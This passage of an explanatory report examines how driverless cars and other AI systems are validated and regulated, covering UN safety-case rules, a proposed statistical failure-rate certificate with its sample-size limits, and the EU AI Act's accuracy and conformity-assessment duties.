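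On a freeway, the nearest safe place to stop may be far away. If fog cuts visibility below the ODD's limit and the next wide shoulder is a kilometer ahead, a car that slows to 30 miles per hour will drive outside its ODD for about 75 seconds before it gets there. A manufacturer therefore has to test the fallback outside the ODD, or the car will be relying on the behavior that has the least evidence behind it.

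The fallback rules are still partly unfinished. The forum's experts amended them shortly before the vote, and a British paper from September 2026 lists open questions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These include how to define the mitigated risk condition, whether the feature should be deactivated afterward, and what the car must record after leaving its ODD. Torens and colleagues found that reactivation is also an open question for aircraft.

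Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety organization pointed out that the text does not clearly define when a car-initiated handover to a person begins. They want the car to reduce its control gradually as the person takes over, and to cancel the handover and bring itself to a safe state if the person is not properly engaged when the time runs out. They also want it to suspend any entertainment it provides that is allowed only during automated driving. If adopted in the next version, these proposals would reduce the danger of late handovers that Zhou and colleagues warn about.

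### The safety case and the checks on it

Manufacturers have to submit a safety case rather than pass a fixed set of tests. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass marks than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and reports from the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the record of that meeting.

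In an invented example, a manufacturer claims that its car does not enter closed freeway lanes. It argues that the car recognizes a closure from at least 250 meters away and needs 170 meters to stop gently from 65 miles per hour. As evidence, it submits results from 10,000 simulated closures and 200 closures built on a test track, along with recordings of 500 real ones.

An assessor would then look for gaps. The track tests might all have taken place in daylight, or the simulations might have included cones but no barrels. Perhaps the car reached 250 meters on average but only 140 meters in the worst tenth of cases, which is too short for a gentle stop. Three cars in a closed lane would refute the claim, and the manufacturer would have to revise the case.

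The UN rules provide several checks on what the manufacturer submits:

- *Audits of the safety management system.* This system consists of the manufacturer's procedures for managing safety, from development until after the cars are in use. The draft requires periodic audits, both internal and external. An audit can establish that a company has a procedure for investigating incursions, but not that its cars recognize cones.
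- *Checks on the test methods.* Evidence can come from simulations, test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer has to show that its simulations are credible, and the authority judges whether they suit the claim.
- *Confirmatory tests.* The authority may ask for demonstrations or further tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists confirmatory testing as part of the assessment. These tests are the most direct check, because the authority can choose a situation that the manufacturer did not prepare for.
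- *Reports from the road.* The manufacturer must monitor its cars in use, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. The cars must also record data on the automated driving, in a standard format and with protection against tampering.

If such rules had applied to Waymo but covered only collisions, its reports would have left out the incursions on Route 101. The European Commission has studied warning signs of a crash in a collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a ranking score of 0.88, and time to collision scored 0.83. Neither sign would necessarily detect an incursion, because a car in an empty closed lane has plenty of room ahead, so authorities would have to count incursions separately.

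### Approval or self-certification

In the European Union, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards. Sidley noted in March 2026 that the United States still had no federal regulation specific to automated driving.

Under the European system, someone outside the company sees the evidence before the public is exposed to the risk. The EU already has such rules for fully automated vehicles. According to a legal text on EUR-Lex, they specify the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities should use and criteria for judging simulation results.

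But a country that recognizes foreign approvals depends on the expertise of an authority it does not control. At a meeting in January, a Swiss delegate asked about a clause on the competencies of approval authorities. The British delegate replied that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval, not to those in countries that accept it.

Approval can also be harder when one company builds the driving system and another builds the car. Approving the driving system separately would avoid repeating the assessment for every car model, but according to a British paper, suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear.

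Self-certification lets companies put new technology on the road sooner, and regulators act after something goes wrong. California's system falls between self-certification and prior approval, since Waymo needs a state permit that the DMV can restrict. The DMV restricted it within a week of the Route 101 incident, but more than a dozen incursions had already occurred by June. An earlier assessment might have found the problem, but it could just as easily have missed the unusual closures that a car handles wrongly.

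Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text as law. Federal vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, but a safety case is a matter of judgment. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced a bill to replace the current state-by-state rules with a federal framework. If it passes, states might lose some of the power that California used in November.

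### Safety cases against pass/fail tests

Fixed tests are the same for every developer, their results are clear, and outsiders can repeat them. But a developer who knows the test can prepare the car for exactly those situations, as language model developers can for a public benchmark. A short list of tests also cannot cover every combination of road, weather and traffic, and fatal crashes are so rare that test drives alone could hardly measure how often they happen. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members include agencies like the DMV, supports the draft's focus on performance instead of prescriptive rules (AAMVA, 2026).

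A safety case can be fitted to a particular car and its operational design domain (ODD), and the manufacturer must explain in it why the evidence is sufficient. However, because the manufacturer writes the case, it may omit things it has not thought of or would rather not mention. "Unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold, so two competent authorities could disagree about the same case.

Regulation No. 185 itself also has gaps. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements with no matching provision for assessing them, and assessments that match no requirement. Assessors have to work out for themselves how to check a requirement that has no assessment provision.

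The arguments could become harder to write with *end-to-end* systems, a newer technology in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera pictures to deciding how to drive. Japan has asked the forum to consider such systems separately, because it is difficult to see how they reach their decisions, reproduce their behavior or find the cause of an accident. It may also be impossible to tell the software by hand that a lane is closed, as in the replay test for Route 101, if the model has no separate step for deciding whether a lane is closed.

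China's mandatory standard builds on the same mix of evidence as the UN rules but adds standardized test scenarios, according to Wang (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. The standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

This combination seems better to me than either approach alone. A car that failed a standard test with a closed lane should not be on a freeway, however good the rest of its safety case, though passing would not prove that it can handle every closure. The test would also be cheap, since it needs only a track, some cones and a few nights' work.

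The forum's rules are likely to change as authorities gain experience. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, an international federation of motoring organizations, calls them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. In the United States, NHTSA is accepting comments until July 31, 2027, on new voluntary guidance for automated driving. The proposed chapters cover topics including work zones and interactions with emergency responders, the two situations in which Waymo's cars failed in November.

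## A proposed statistical certificate for failure rates

The UN rules forbid "unreasonable risk" in a driverless car but set no numerical limit. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find the same gap in AI regulation generally. Several governments require developers to keep risks acceptable, but none has said what failure rate is acceptable or how to measure it. Levy and Perl propose a certificate to fill this gap.

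A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to, such as camera images with up to a set level of noise. A tester would then sample the system's outputs on inputs in that range and calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system would pass if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit. The tester needs the system's confidence scores but not its code or weights, so outside bodies could do the testing, including the assessment bodies the EU AI Act already provides for.

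Levy and Perl compare choosing a limit to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some accidents in exchange for mobility. They therefore want the public and its regulators, not engineers, to make that choice.

The proposed certificate is modeled on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. That target applies to the function, not to every part. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) gives the example of jet engines, which occasionally fail. Manufacturers calculate the average time between failures and use it to show that the system as a whole is safe.

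### From one picture to a failure rate

The certificate relies on two existing tools. The first, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), estimates how often small random changes to one input make a classifier give a confident wrong answer. For a picture, it works like this:

1. The tester makes many copies of the picture, usually 1,000, and changes the pixels of each copy at random, up to a set limit.
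2. The classifier processes every copy, and the tester records the highest confidence it gives to any *wrong* class.
3. A statistical check, the Anderson–Darling test, shows whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.
4. If they don't, the software replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, choosing λ to bring the scores closer to a bell curve, and repeats the check. This is the Box–Cox transformation. If the scores fail again, RoMA gives no result.
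5. The tester calculates how many standard deviations separate the average score from a confidence threshold, such as 60 percent. The share of the bell curve beyond the threshold is the estimated failure rate.

For one picture, Levy and Katz found an average wrong-class score of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which gives a failure rate of about 4 percent. For another picture, the scores needed the transformation. The threshold was then 3.7 standard deviations above the average, which on a bell curve gives a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000.

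Levy and Katz consider failures too rare to count directly, so they use a bell curve to estimate their rate, even when none occur in the sample.

The threshold means that a wrong answer given with 55 percent confidence does not count as a failure. Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is that low, so the failure rate is meaningful only if the system gives that warning.

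### From one picture to a whole class

The second tool, gRoMA, extends this to a whole class of inputs, such as pictures of airplanes. It draws a sample of these pictures, keeps the ones the classifier gets right, runs RoMA on each, and averages the results. It then uses *Hoeffding's inequality* to limit how far this average is likely to be from the true one:

chance that the average is too high by more than t ≤ e^(−2nt²/R²)

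Here n is the number of pictures and R is the width of the range in which a single result can fall.

In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested an image classifier on 100 pictures from each of ten classes. Its robustness, meaning the share of small changes it withstood, ranged from 99.52 percent for cats and ships to 99.91 percent for airplanes. They allowed a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so even the best result, for airplanes, guarantees only that the failure rate is below about 5.1 percent.

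That guarantee also depends on R. Robustness scores range from 0 to 1, so R should be 1. The formula then limits the chance of an error above 5 points to at most 61 percent. The researchers got a limit below 0.16 percent for every class by setting R to ten standard deviations of the scores, which they justified by assuming a bell curve.

The scores of different pictures probably don't follow a bell curve. In the earlier experiment by Levy and Katz on another network, airplanes had an average robustness of 99.14 percent and a standard deviation of 5.18 points. A bell curve with those values would put more than 40 percent of the pictures above 100 percent, which is impossible. Most pictures must have scored close to 100 percent and a few very badly. A sample of 100 pictures can easily miss a few bad ones.

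### Checking RoMA against exact counts

For very small networks, a program called Exact Count can calculate the true failure rate. It divides the input space into smaller and smaller regions until each one is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared it with RoMA on six networks:

| True failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% |
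| 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 95.35% | 95.41% |

All six estimates are within one percentage point of the true failure rate, although four are too low, which is the dangerous direction. But these networks all fail often. An error of one percentage point hardly matters when the true rate is 50 percent, but it is ten million times the aviation limit of one in a billion.

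The researchers also ran RoMA on five networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and it produced estimates between 0.8 and 2.8 percent. They could not compare these estimates with the true rates because Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours.

Another test used two versions of a small language model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The researchers introduced typing errors, and the scores did not follow a bell curve even after the transformation. The robustness estimates from 500 sentences, 94.44 and 93.94 percent, were still close to the 94.61 and 93.84 percent found by an exhaustive run through all the possible typos. The failures were again common enough to count.

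### The emergency-braking example

Levy and Perl work through how an authority might certify a camera system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. They did not test a real system, and they give no pictures, sample size or measured failure rate. They acknowledge that full validation on a deployed system is still needed.

They start from the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among the conditions that could cause a failure. The sum of each condition's failure rate, multiplied by the share of time the car spends in that condition, must stay within the limit. They name three conditions but give no figures, so the numbers here are invented:

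| Condition | Share of driving time | Allowed failures per billion hours in that condition | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare from the sun or headlights | 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Electronic noise in an aging sensor | 100% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

This gives engineers a separate target for each problem, and if the system misses one, they know what to retrain it on. However, the sum leaves out combinations. Low sun on a scratched lens may be much worse than either problem alone, so it would need its own row.

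The tester would then collect pictures of pedestrians that the system recognizes correctly, simulate glare, scratches and noise in them, and run gRoMA. The simulation has to be realistic. The experiments on RoMA changed each pixel slightly and at random, but a scratch can hide a whole line of neighboring pixels.

### Billions of samples, or billions of billions

Levy and Perl note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a one-in-a-billion limit requires at 99 percent confidence. They don't give the number, which is about 2.3 × 10^18.

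A test based on a run of independent cases without a failure, like the earlier example with 299 cases, needs far fewer cases. Ruling out a failure rate of p at 99 percent confidence takes ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p) cases without a failure, or roughly 4.6/p. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to results between 0 and 1, requires 4.6/(2t²) cases, where t is the margin of error.

| Failure rate to rule out, at 99% confidence | Samples if none fail | Samples if one fails | Samples by Hoeffding's inequality |
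|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 662 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 6,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 6.6 billion | 2.3 × 10^18 |

Making the limit a thousand times stricter multiplies the first number by a thousand but Hoeffding's by a million. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any results between 0 and 1, including results that vary as much as coin tosses, whose average converges slowly. When failures are rare, nearly every result is the same, so a long run without a failure is much stronger evidence than the inequality reflects. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

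At 1,000 pictures a second, a computer would need 53 days to process 4.6 billion pictures and about 73 million years to process 2.3 × 10^18. Even 4.6 billion pictures would not be enough if they were all altered copies of a few thousand originals, because such copies are not independent samples of what a car encounters on the road.

The tester also has to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains why, using ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard that uses the same failure-free rule to set the length of a road test. If the car behaves dangerously during the test, the company can't extend the test until the numbers look better, because this would make an unsafe car more likely to pass. It has to start a new test, first fixing the car if the fault is serious enough.

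### Proving safety by driving

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND. It starts from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. At 99 percent confidence, the distance rises to about 422 million miles.

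These distances assume that nobody dies. If there are deaths, measuring the death rate to within 20 percent takes about 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test with an 80 percent chance of proving it takes about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before the cars go on sale, companies can't establish by test driving alone that the cars cause few enough deaths. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

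Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost the distance in the first calculation. But most of those miles came from carrying passengers, so the public was already exposed to the risk. They also came from successive versions of the software, and 89 percent of them were in the Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles areas, so they are weak evidence about a new version in a snowy city.

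Testing a safer stand-in is one way to avoid the danger and cost of testing a critical system. *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a robot vacuum with similar navigation software could stand in for a driverless car. The results apply to the car only to the extent that the two systems fail in similar ways, which would be very hard to show for failures that occur once in a billion hours.

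### The far end of the bell curve

RoMA avoids these huge samples by assuming a bell curve. A one-in-a-billion result is six standard deviations from the average, but the most extreme of 1,000 copies is usually only a little over three. The Anderson–Darling test can check the curve only where there are data, so the rest of the estimate is extrapolation, like using the wing model at 0.95 times the speed of sound.

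Suppose a classifier has a narrow flaw that makes it fail on one copy in a million, and its scores on the rest follow a perfect bell curve. A sample of 1,000 copies has only a 0.1 percent chance of including a failure. RoMA could therefore report a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is a thousand times higher. Levy and Perl recognize that sampling can miss such a flaw and that RoMA can then certify an unsafe system.

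Even with a perfect bell curve, if 1,000 copies give an estimate of one in a billion, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 in a billion. RoMA doesn't report this range, and gRoMA's error bound covers only the choice of pictures.

In the experiments by Levy and Katz, fewer than 13 percent of the pictures had normally distributed scores before the transformation. Even with the transformation, RoMA gave no result for almost 10 percent of the pictures at one noise level, and for 18 percent of the runs across a range of noise levels. If the tester leaves those pictures out, the certificate covers only the inputs that suit the method.

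### Errors that the certificate leaves out

gRoMA discards every picture that the classifier gets wrong before the tester adds any noise, and Levy and Perl keep this rule in the braking example. Suppose a system misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians in clear, undisturbed pictures but recognizes the other 900 so firmly that noise almost never changes the result. It could earn a certificate for one failure in a billion while missing one pedestrian in ten. The drone in the German flight test missed about 13 percent of people inside its operating limits, so this is a realistic worry. Levy and Perl don't discuss it among the threats to their method, but the remedy is simple: count those pictures as failures.

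The example also compares a failure rate per picture with a limit per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 in an hour. If one misread picture counts as a failure, the limit of one failure in a billion hours allows only about 3 errors in 100 trillion pictures. But a single misread picture rarely causes a crash. If the car has to brake for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours and a failure means missing that person entirely, the same limit allows one failure in a million encounters. The two targets differ by a factor of 36 million, so the authority has to define a failure before it can apply the limit.

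### Narrowing the domain or adding a monitor

Levy and Perl exclude out-of-distribution inputs and deliberate attacks from the certificate. If road conditions move outside the tested range, the certified failure rate no longer applies. Levy and Perl offer several ways to deal with such shifts and with scores that don't follow a bell curve.

One option is to narrow the domain until the scores follow a normal distribution, and to mark the rest as uncertified. For a language model, Levy and colleagues suggest testing replacements with similar words instead of typing errors. In their experiment, 75 to 82 percent of sentences then had normally distributed scores. This makes the certificate accurate about what it covers, but users will still make typos, which it won't cover. As with the settings of the suitability filter, the authority should fix the domain before the test and require a new test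 after any change.

Another option is to try every possible input, as with the typos. This needs no assumption about the scores, but a camera can produce far too many different pictures to test them all.

For conditions outside the domain, the proposal adds a runtime monitor that triggers a fallback, such as a safe stop, much like the aircraft monitor tested in Germany. This is sensible, but it requires a failure rate for the monitor as well. Suppose a car spends 1 percent of its time in fog that the certificate doesn't cover, the monitor misses one such hour in 1,000, and the unprotected system fails once in 100 hours of fog. The failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 per hour, or one failure in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the limit even if the system never fails in clear weather.

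### What a certificate for 1 in 1,000 could establish

A tester can certify modest failure rates without relying on a bell curve. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the tester can draw 4,603 cases at random from real use within the stated domain and count the ones the system gets wrong. This requires only the system's answers and the correct ones. If an expert takes two minutes to check each case, the full check takes about 153 hours.

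A system's true failure rate has to be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. If the rate is 1 in 2,000, the system has only a 10 percent chance of getting through 4,603 cases without a failure, and at 1 in 10,000 it has a 63 percent chance. A developer can improve these odds by agreeing beforehand to a larger sample with a few failures allowed.

If the authority wants a separate limit for each class or condition, it also needs a separate sample for each. Levy and Katz found that confident errors under noise were more than four times as common for cats as for trucks. They suggest that users could hold a traffic-sign reader to a stricter standard for stop signs than for parking signs.

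Modest certificates can still help meet a strict safety target. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But heavy rain can impair both at once, so a tester would have to check how often they fail together.

A retest can be inconclusive, although Levy and Perl argue that it "either confirms or defeats the original certificate", which would make the claim easy for outsiders to check. In a second sample of 4,603 cases, no failures would confirm the limit of 1 in 1,000 at the 99 percent level, and 11 or more would refute it at the same level. Between 1 and 10 failures would do neither, so the authority would have to decide in advance whether the system keeps its certificate while the tester collects more cases.

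## The EU AI Act's rules on intended use and declared accuracy

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It came into force in August 2024, but many of its duties start later. It requires the *provider*, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, to state what the system is for and how accurate it is. Like the UN rules for driverless cars, it sets no maximum failure rate. The organization that uses the system is the *deployer*.

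The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, grading exams, scoring credit and identifying people by their faces. The second covers AI in products that must already be checked by an outside assessor under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, probably including an eye-screening system like IDx-DR. Aircraft and cars stay mostly under the laws of their own sectors. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this approach to machinery.

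### What the provider has to state and show

The provider sets the system's boundary by stating its *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use the provider has in mind, including the specific context and conditions (reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Sales materials count as well as the manual. If the manual limits a system to one country but the brochure promises that it works across Europe, an authority can hold the provider to the brochure. The intended purpose is closer to an operational design domain than to a validated domain, because it records what the provider wants the system to do.

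The test evidence comes in with the accuracy figures. The European Commission's *Article 13*, from its online edition of the amended Act, lists what the instructions for use must contain, including:

- the intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested and that users can expect, with the accuracy metrics;
- any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level;
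- any known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people and specifications for its input data.

Article 11 in the Commission's edition also requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. This documentation is for authorities and outside assessors, not the public. According to the Commission's *Annex IV*, it includes the test logs, test reports signed and dated by the people responsible, and the main characteristics of the test data. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

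The provider must also explain in the documentation why its metrics suit the system, because a metric can make a poor system look good. For example, if 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable for a job, a program that rejects everyone is 95 percent accurate. An assessor who reads the explanation can ask how many of the 50 suitable applicants the program found.

Four other duties concern how the provider tests the system and how people supervise it:

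- *Risk management* (Article 9). The provider looks for foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and tests the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set beforehand.
- *Logging* (Article 12). The system automatically records events that help people recognize risks and monitor its operation.
- *Human oversight* (Article 14). The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected performance, disregard an output and stop the system.
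- *Monitoring after sale* (Article 72). The provider collects and analyzes data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and checks whether it still meets the requirements.

### What the Act leaves open

The Act has no numerical threshold for accuracy. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level, which under *Recital 74* depends on the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act also doesn't clearly define accuracy or robustness. Article 9 requires thresholds, but the provider sets them. A provider that declares 70 percent accuracy and delivers it has been honest, and an authority that objects has to argue that 70 percent is inappropriate, an argument that Levy and Perl's certificate would replace with a number.

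The Act also does not specify a method for detecting when a system has left its domain. A provider could install a runtime monitor like the one on the German drone, or rely on logs and attentive staff. Staff who look at one case at a time will miss some kinds of shift, such as the change in antibiotic orders in the sepsis example.

The Act places no general duty on providers to report model confidence. Providers must give deployers the information they need to interpret the output, where applicable, so a provider whose system displays a score may have to explain it. But the Act doesn't expressly require the score to be calibrated. A recruiter may see that an applicant got 82 points without learning how often applicants with 82 points turn out to be suitable.

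### Who assesses which system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a *conformity assessment* to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. Who carries it out depends on the type of system. The rules for Annex III in this table come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, and the rule for products from the Omnibus.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
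|---|---|
| Annex III, except biometrics: infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, justice | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the official technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if the standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

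If the police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

Every provider of a listed biometric system needs an outside assessor until the standards are published. Providers that follow the standards can then assess themselves, so publishing them may reduce the number of outside checks.

A provider that assesses itself follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which doesn't require anyone outside the company to see the test reports before the system is sold. The provider verifies its own quality management, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and registers it in an EU database.

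### What a notified body is and what it may test

A *notified body* is an organization that tests and certifies products, and that a national authority has found competent and reported to the Commission. Article 31 requires it to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help develop or market high-risk systems, and it may not offer consultancy that would compromise its judgment. Under Article 33, it may subcontract work only if the provider agrees, and it remains fully responsible for that work.

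These rules prevent a notified body from assessing its own work, but they leave one conflict of interest in place. The provider can choose any suitable notified body and is its customer, so a body known for being strict may lose business. National authorities are supposed to counteract this by supervising the bodies.

Competence is a separate problem, because a laboratory that knows X-ray machines may know little about chatbots. In the Omnibus, the European Union introduced codes that specify which systems each body may assess. Separate codes cover remote biometric identification and emotion recognition, for example, and machine learning on images and generative AI.

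Annex VII gives a notified body considerable powers:

1. It examines the technical documentation, and can get full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them.
2. It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests.
3. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it carries out adequate tests itself.
4. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can get access to the trained model, including its parameters.

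After issuing the certificate, the body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. A certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a product, and the provider can apply to renew it.

With these powers, a notified body could test a system itself as well as review the provider's documents. If a provider declares 99 percent accuracy for a face recognition system in indoor light, the body could test the system on new pictures, dim the light step by step, and record where accuracy starts to fall. But the Act doesn't require the body to look for that point, or to run any tests of its own if it is satisfied with the provider's.

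### Dates and missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems. The Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

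A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of an Annex III system before December 2, 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance. A provider with a weak product therefore has a reason to sell it early and avoid significant design changes.

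One reason for the delay is that the harmonised standards are late. A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that European standards organizations write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows it, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards organizations missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August.

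The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The others, including those on accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment, were still in development. So a provider can now look up how to organize its testing, but not how to measure accuracy in a way authorities will presume adequate. Until those standards exist, it has to describe its own solution in the technical documentation without knowing whether an authority will accept it.

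### A CV-screening tool in another country

An invented example shows how these rules work together. A German company develops a tool that reads English-language job applications and sorts them into "invite" and "reject". It tests the tool on 2,000 applications to employers in Germany, and the tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 88 percent of them. The company first sells the tool in 2028, so the exemption for older systems doesn't apply. An employer in Poland buys it.

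School grades run from 1 to 6 in both Germany and Poland, but 1 is the best grade in Germany and the worst in Poland. A Polish applicant with a grade of 5 did very well, but the tool has learned to treat a 5 as a failing grade. An alarm for unfamiliar grades would not go off, because 5 is an ordinary value in both countries.

**What the provider must have declared.** The instructions must state the intended purpose, the 88 percent figure and what it measures, and foreseeable circumstances that affect it, which in a common market include foreign grading scales. The provider could limit the tool to applicants with German qualifications. If it advertises the tool for all of Europe, that becomes part of the intended purpose. German test data are then no longer enough, because Article 10 requires the data to take account of the geographical setting of the intended use.

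As the deployer, the Polish employer must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. As far as it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative for the intended purpose. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it must also inform workers before using such a system in the workplace and inform people when a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them.

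If the instructions limit the tool to German qualifications, the employer breaks the rules by using it on Polish ones. If they set no such limit, the employer may be following the rules while rejecting its best applicants. It could check the tool by having its recruiters judge 300 applications. If the tool agreed with them on only 213, or 71 percent, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so chance could not explain the drop from 88 percent. But the Act doesn't specifically require this test. If the employer has reason to think the tool endangers people's rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

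According to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It also takes them on if it turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to rank applicants.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Retraining the tool on Polish applications would probably count, so the employer would have to write its own documentation and assess the new version. Under the Omnibus, the German company would have to help by supplying its technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

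If the employer uses the tool unchanged, its status as a provider is much less clear, because a substantial modification is defined as a type of change to the system. An employer that tries to fix the problem could therefore have far more duties than one that ignores it. The employer that ignores it may still have broken the instructions, but someone would have to detect the breach.

No outsider has to check the tool before it goes on sale, because recruitment systems fall under internal control. Starting to use it in Poland doesn't trigger a new check either. A journalist or a trade union could read the instructions in the EU database and see that the 88 percent figure comes from German applications, but they couldn't see how the tool performs in Poland.

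An authority might get involved after a complaint, but a rejected applicant knows only about their own rejection. A body that protects equal treatment can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, and can ask it to organize a test if the documents are not enough. Providers must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage and violations of fundamental rights. Discrimination against Polish applicants might count, but a 29 percent error rate alone would not.

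If the German company had also developed the general-purpose AI model inside the tool, the Commission's AI Office would be in charge instead of the national authorities. The AI Office can inspect the company's premises, demand access to the system and appoint independent experts. It would have four months to decide whether to act on a request from the Polish authority.

### Is self-assessment enough?

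The main objection to internal control is that companies have a conflict of interest when they judge their own tests. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Epic reported a much better result for its first sepsis model than researchers at Michigan later found, partly because the two sides defined sepsis differently. An internal assessment could easily miss such a disagreement, because the same company chooses the definition and checks the result. In chemicals regulation, where companies also justify their own models, Britain's HSE completed 13 checks in 2025 and had to request more data in six of them. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) also reports "regulatory blind spots" in those procedures.

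Lawmakers defended self-assessment partly on the grounds that outside assessors had limited capacity. In recital 125 of the Act, they explain that professional certifiers have most of their experience in product safety, so outside assessment should stay limited at first. Countries' delays in setting up their systems for conformity assessment, which the European Union acknowledges in the Omnibus, support this argument. The Omnibus also lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices check the AI in those products before receiving a separate designation under the Act, provided they apply for one by January 28, 2028. If every recruitment and credit-scoring tool needed a certificate as well, providers might wait a long time for an assessor, and some assessors would have little experience with the work.

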